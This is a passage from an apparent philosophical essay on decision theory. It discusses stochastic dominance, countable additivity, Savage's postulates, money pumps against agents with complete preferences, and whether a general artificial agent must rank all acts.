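The second ticket gives the same chances of the same things, each improved by a cent. Stochastic dominance compares the tickets only by their chances of giving outcomes at least as good as any given one, so it requires the agent to prefer the second. Yet however the coin lands, she does not prefer the second ticket's outcome to the first's. Some philosophers infer that she is free not to prefer the second ticket. Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance. An agent with a committee also prefers the second ticket, because its value is exactly one cent higher on each of her probability functions, so in this case the gap in her preferences does not prevent her from taking a free improvement.

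### When expected utility misses an improvement

Agents with complete preferences do not always do so well. Consider the lottery over the whole numbers in which each number has probability 0, and suppose utility equals money. One act pays nothing. Another pays 1/n dollars if the number n comes up, so it pays $1 if the number is 1, $0.50 if it is 2, and so on. The second act pays more whichever number comes up, but it has the same expected utility. The numbers from 1 to 100 have a combined probability of 0, and the second act pays less than a cent for every other number, so its expected utility is less than a cent. The same reasoning works for any smaller positive amount, so its expected utility is 0.

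According to Stinchcombe's *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (1997), Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish used this pair of acts in 1983. An agent who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two acts, so has no reason to accept a gift that is certain to be worth something.

Savage's seventh postulate, which *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes as a strong form of dominance, does not rule out a tie here. It implies only that the act paying nothing is no better than the other. The conflict does not arise if an act has only finitely many possible prizes. The states in which such an act does better then fall into finitely many groups, each with a fixed improvement, and if the groups together have positive probability, so does at least one of them.

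Countable additivity prevents the tie. If the probabilities of the numbers must add up to 1, some number n has a positive probability p, and the second act is worth at least p/n dollars. The argument also works when there are uncountably many states. Suppose one act is better than another throughout an event of positive probability. We can group the states by whether the improvement is at least 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. If every group had probability 0, by countable additivity the whole event would too. So at least one group has positive probability, and the improvement there raises expected utility.

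In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, Shuo Li (2026) presents two theorems, proved with Jingni Yang, showing that such ties are unavoidable in Savage's theory. In both, consequences are amounts on a continuous scale, such as money. The dominance condition is that the agent strictly prefers one act to another if the first is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event that the agent does not treat as having probability 0. The first theorem is that no preferences satisfy both this condition and Savage's seven postulates if there are countably infinitely many states. The second extends this result to uncountably many states, assuming the axiom of constructibility.

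The proof of the first theorem generalises the lottery. Savage's probability allows any event to be divided in any proportion, but a single state cannot be divided, so it must have probability 0. We number the states and start from an act that pays the same in every state, choosing a payoff at which the utility function does not jump. Such a payoff exists because a function that never decreases can have only countably many jumps. We then raise the act's payoff in state n so that utility increases by less than 1/n. The improved act is better in every state but has the same expected utility.

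With more states, we can repeat this if some event of positive probability splits into countably many events of probability 0. The second proof starts by assuming that no event of positive probability splits this way.

1. Single states have probability 0, but all of them together have probability 1. There is therefore a smallest number κ of probability-zero events that can together have positive probability, and by supposition κ is uncountable.
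2. As with single points on the rim, only countably many events that do not overlap can have positive probability.
3. By results of David Fremlin, κ must then be weakly inaccessible, which implies that it does not come immediately after any smaller infinite size. It must also either be no larger than the number of points on a line or be a measurable cardinal.
4. The axiom of constructibility rules out both. It implies the continuum hypothesis, so the only uncountable size up to that of the line is the one immediately after the whole numbers. Dana Scott proved that it also excludes measurable cardinals.

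The axiom of constructibility, V = L, says that every set appears at some stage of Gödel's construction, where each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from earlier stages. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the axiom, but anyone who believes that measurable cardinals exist has to reject it. For the spinner, the weaker continuum hypothesis is enough to complete the proof, because κ cannot exceed the number of points on the rim.

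Without such an assumption there may be exceptions. Ulam studied countably additive probabilities that are defined on every set of points and give each point probability 0. If one existed for the rim, an agent could use it to rank every gamble by expected utility and would respect dominance.

Earlier authors had found parts of this result. Peter Wakker proved in 1993 that Savage's axioms usually lead to violations of strict stochastic dominance, and Stinchcombe gave the example of the whole numbers. The new theorems show that every preference ranking of Savage's kind contains such a tie, whichever probability the agent has. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presents the conflict more cautiously. It lists five ways to block the construction: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, or a restriction on acts, on consequences or on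 states. If all payoffs are whole cents, for example, improvements cannot shrink towards zero. With countably many states, an explicit dominance axiom blocks the construction by leaving no ranking that also satisfies Savage's postulates.

It is debatable how serious the ties are. Stinchcombe observes that the example involves little dominance, because for any positive amount, however small, the agent is certain (in the sense of probability 1) that the better act will gain her less than that. She therefore expects the improvement she misses to be negligible.

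### Sure losses for agents with complete preferences

A tie would be more worrying if a trader could profit from it. Shuo Li says in a comment that the joint work also yields a simple Dutch book against Savage's expected utility. But according to the essay itself, exploiting the tie depends on further assumptions about trade and compensation.

The tie alone gives the trader only a non-forcing pump. He can ask the agent to give up the act that pays 1/n dollars and get nothing in return. She is indifferent, so she may agree, and then she is certain to be worse off, but she may also refuse. To make her prefer the trade, he would have to add something she values, such as a cent. But if he pays her a cent, she comes out ahead whenever n is above 100.

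Other failures of countable additivity allow more, including a certain loss. Stinchcombe describes a set of bets that Ernest Adams devised in 1962. An agent gives the number n probability 1/4 for n = 1, 1/8 for n = 2, 1/16 for n = 3, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 is not assigned to any number. For each n, she can receive 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars if she promises to pay 75 cents should n come up. The first bet gives her 25 cents for a one-in-four risk of paying 75, so she expects to gain about 6 cents. For every other bet, her expected gain is the same fraction of the payment she receives. If she accepts them all, she receives 50 cents in total and must pay 75 cents whichever number comes up.

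This loss requires infinitely many bets, and de Finetti's definition of coherence allows only finitely many. Seidenfeld and Schervish found a money pump that needs only two trades. In their example, a positive integer is drawn along with a colour, which is red or blue with probability 1/2 each. Given blue, the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Given red, it has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the probabilities of the individual numbers sum to only 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 is not assigned to any particular number.

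Suppose a ticket pays 60 cents on blue and nothing on red. Before the agent learns the number, the ticket is worth 30 cents to her, so she prefers a sure 35 cents. But given any number, blue is twice as likely as red, so once she learns the number, the ticket is worth 40 cents and she prefers it. A trader can charge her a small fee to exchange the ticket for 35 cents, reveal the number, and charge her another fee to change back.

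An agent with foresight would decline the first exchange, but a trader can exploit foresight too. Suppose she holds the 35 cents and knows that he will reveal the number and then offer her the ticket. She predicts that she will accept and end up with something she now values at 30 cents. If he offers to cancel the later offer for 4 cents, she pays and keeps 31 cents. She could have kept all 35 by refusing both offers.

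This agent has complete preferences and maximises expected utility. The individual states in her example have positive probability, which Savage's P6 forbids, but attaching an independent spinner to each state removes the violation without changing the calculation. The argument against her uses separability and backward induction, as does Gustafsson's argument against preference gaps. Anyone who defends her by allowing her to stick to a plan must allow the agent with the lamp bet to do the same.

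Stinchcombe notes that a probability permits reversals of this kind, for some countable list of things the agent might learn, exactly when it is not countably additive. Under the continuum hypothesis, no agent who satisfies Savage's axioms for all gambles on a spinner has a countably additive probability. So if vulnerability to such trades shows that preferences are irrational, it counts against every complete ranking of this type as well as against incomplete preferences.

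Stinchcombe would keep Savage's rankings and reinterpret them. He shows how to embed the agent's states in a larger collection that has a countably additive probability. In the lottery, the new states lie beyond all the whole numbers, and the act that paid 1/n pays nothing in them. The two acts are then equal with probability 1, which removes the puzzle. In Adams's example, half of the probability belongs to new states in which the agent owes none of the 75-cent penalties, so she is no longer certain to lose. However, the larger collection has nonmeasurable sets of its own, to which she can assign no probability.

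### The universal domain and general artificial agents

Shuo Li sets out which combinations of assumptions are possible. "Finite" here means that the probability is finitely but not countably additive.

| Acts to be ranked | Rule | Additivity | Strict dominance | Shuo Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable acts only | Expected utility | Countable | Yes | Possible and widely used |
| All acts | Expected utility | Countable | Either way | Impossible |
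| All acts | Expected utility | Finite | Yes | Impossible |
| All acts | Some other rule | Finite | Yes | Unknown |
| All acts | Some other rule | Countable | Yes | Probably open |

Both impossibility results depend on Savage's other axioms and, when there are uncountably many states, on set theory. An agent who gives the number n probability 1/2ⁿ can rank all bounded gambles on the whole numbers by expected utility. Her probability covers every set of numbers and is countably additive, and she respects dominance. She violates only P6, because her single states have positive probability. Shuo Li suspects that the universal domain is mainly responsible for the impossibilities. With countably many states, it cannot be the whole explanation, because this agent has a universal domain and still respects dominance.

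An agent can also keep Savage's probability and break its ties, for example with the hyperreal probability built from finite samples of states. If one act is at least as good as another in every state and better in one, its average utility is higher in every sample that contains that state, so it wins the tie-break. The resulting ranking is complete, covers all acts and respects dominance even when two acts differ in only one state. It violates P6, because even the smallest loss on an event of positive probability outweighs a tie-break. Like the hyperreal probability, it depends on a form of the axiom of choice. Completeness and dominance are therefore compatible on a universal domain, but they conflict in Savage's theory because it measures every preference in real numbers.

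Shuo Li wants to keep the universal domain because an artificial agent that is general by definition should be able to evaluate all acts, so a theory that covers only the measurable ones is incomplete. Manifund's *Three impossibility theorems for behavioral AI alignment*, a funding proposal that includes the joint work, goes further and presents the result as turning Thornley's criticism into a theorem. It also predicts that referees will object about measurability.

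The usual reply is to restrict the domain, as Villegas did, and require countable additivity. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) note that users of Savage's theorem must give up countable additivity, whereas users of alternative derivations must accept it. Stinchcombe points out that an agent loses little freedom by considering only measurable acts, since she can change a measurable act in any single state, to any consequence, and the result is still measurable. Any event a computer can recognise is also measurable, so the restriction would not rule out any bet that a general agent running on a computer could settle for itself.

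This reply works for the spinner but not for the whole numbers. If there are only countably many states, every countably additive probability leaves some event of positive probability that the agent cannot divide, however she restricts the domain, so she has to give up P6. Excluding the acts in the example as too exotic for a general agent would also be odd, because a program can easily calculate 1/n. The exotic element is the belief that a number will come up although each number has probability 0. Shuo Li's argument about generality supports ranking many kinds of acts, but not that belief.

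### One utility function and one probability

An agent who wants to avoid exploitation has good reason not to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if her preferences are incomplete, because Gustafsson's money-pump argument against such cycles does not assume completeness. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity rely on completeness as a premise. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can resist those arguments too, along with the conclusion that she must maximise a single utility function.

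The case for a single probability has a similar weak point. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the lamp lights, and the agent will buy it for 30 cents or sell it for 70 cents but won't trade at any price in between. Each trade she makes has nonnegative expected value under every probability function in her committee, so no finite combination of these trades can lose her money in every state. She may still pass up bets that another agent would take. De Finetti obtains a single number for the lamp only because the rules of his betting game require her to name one price at which she would both buy and sell.
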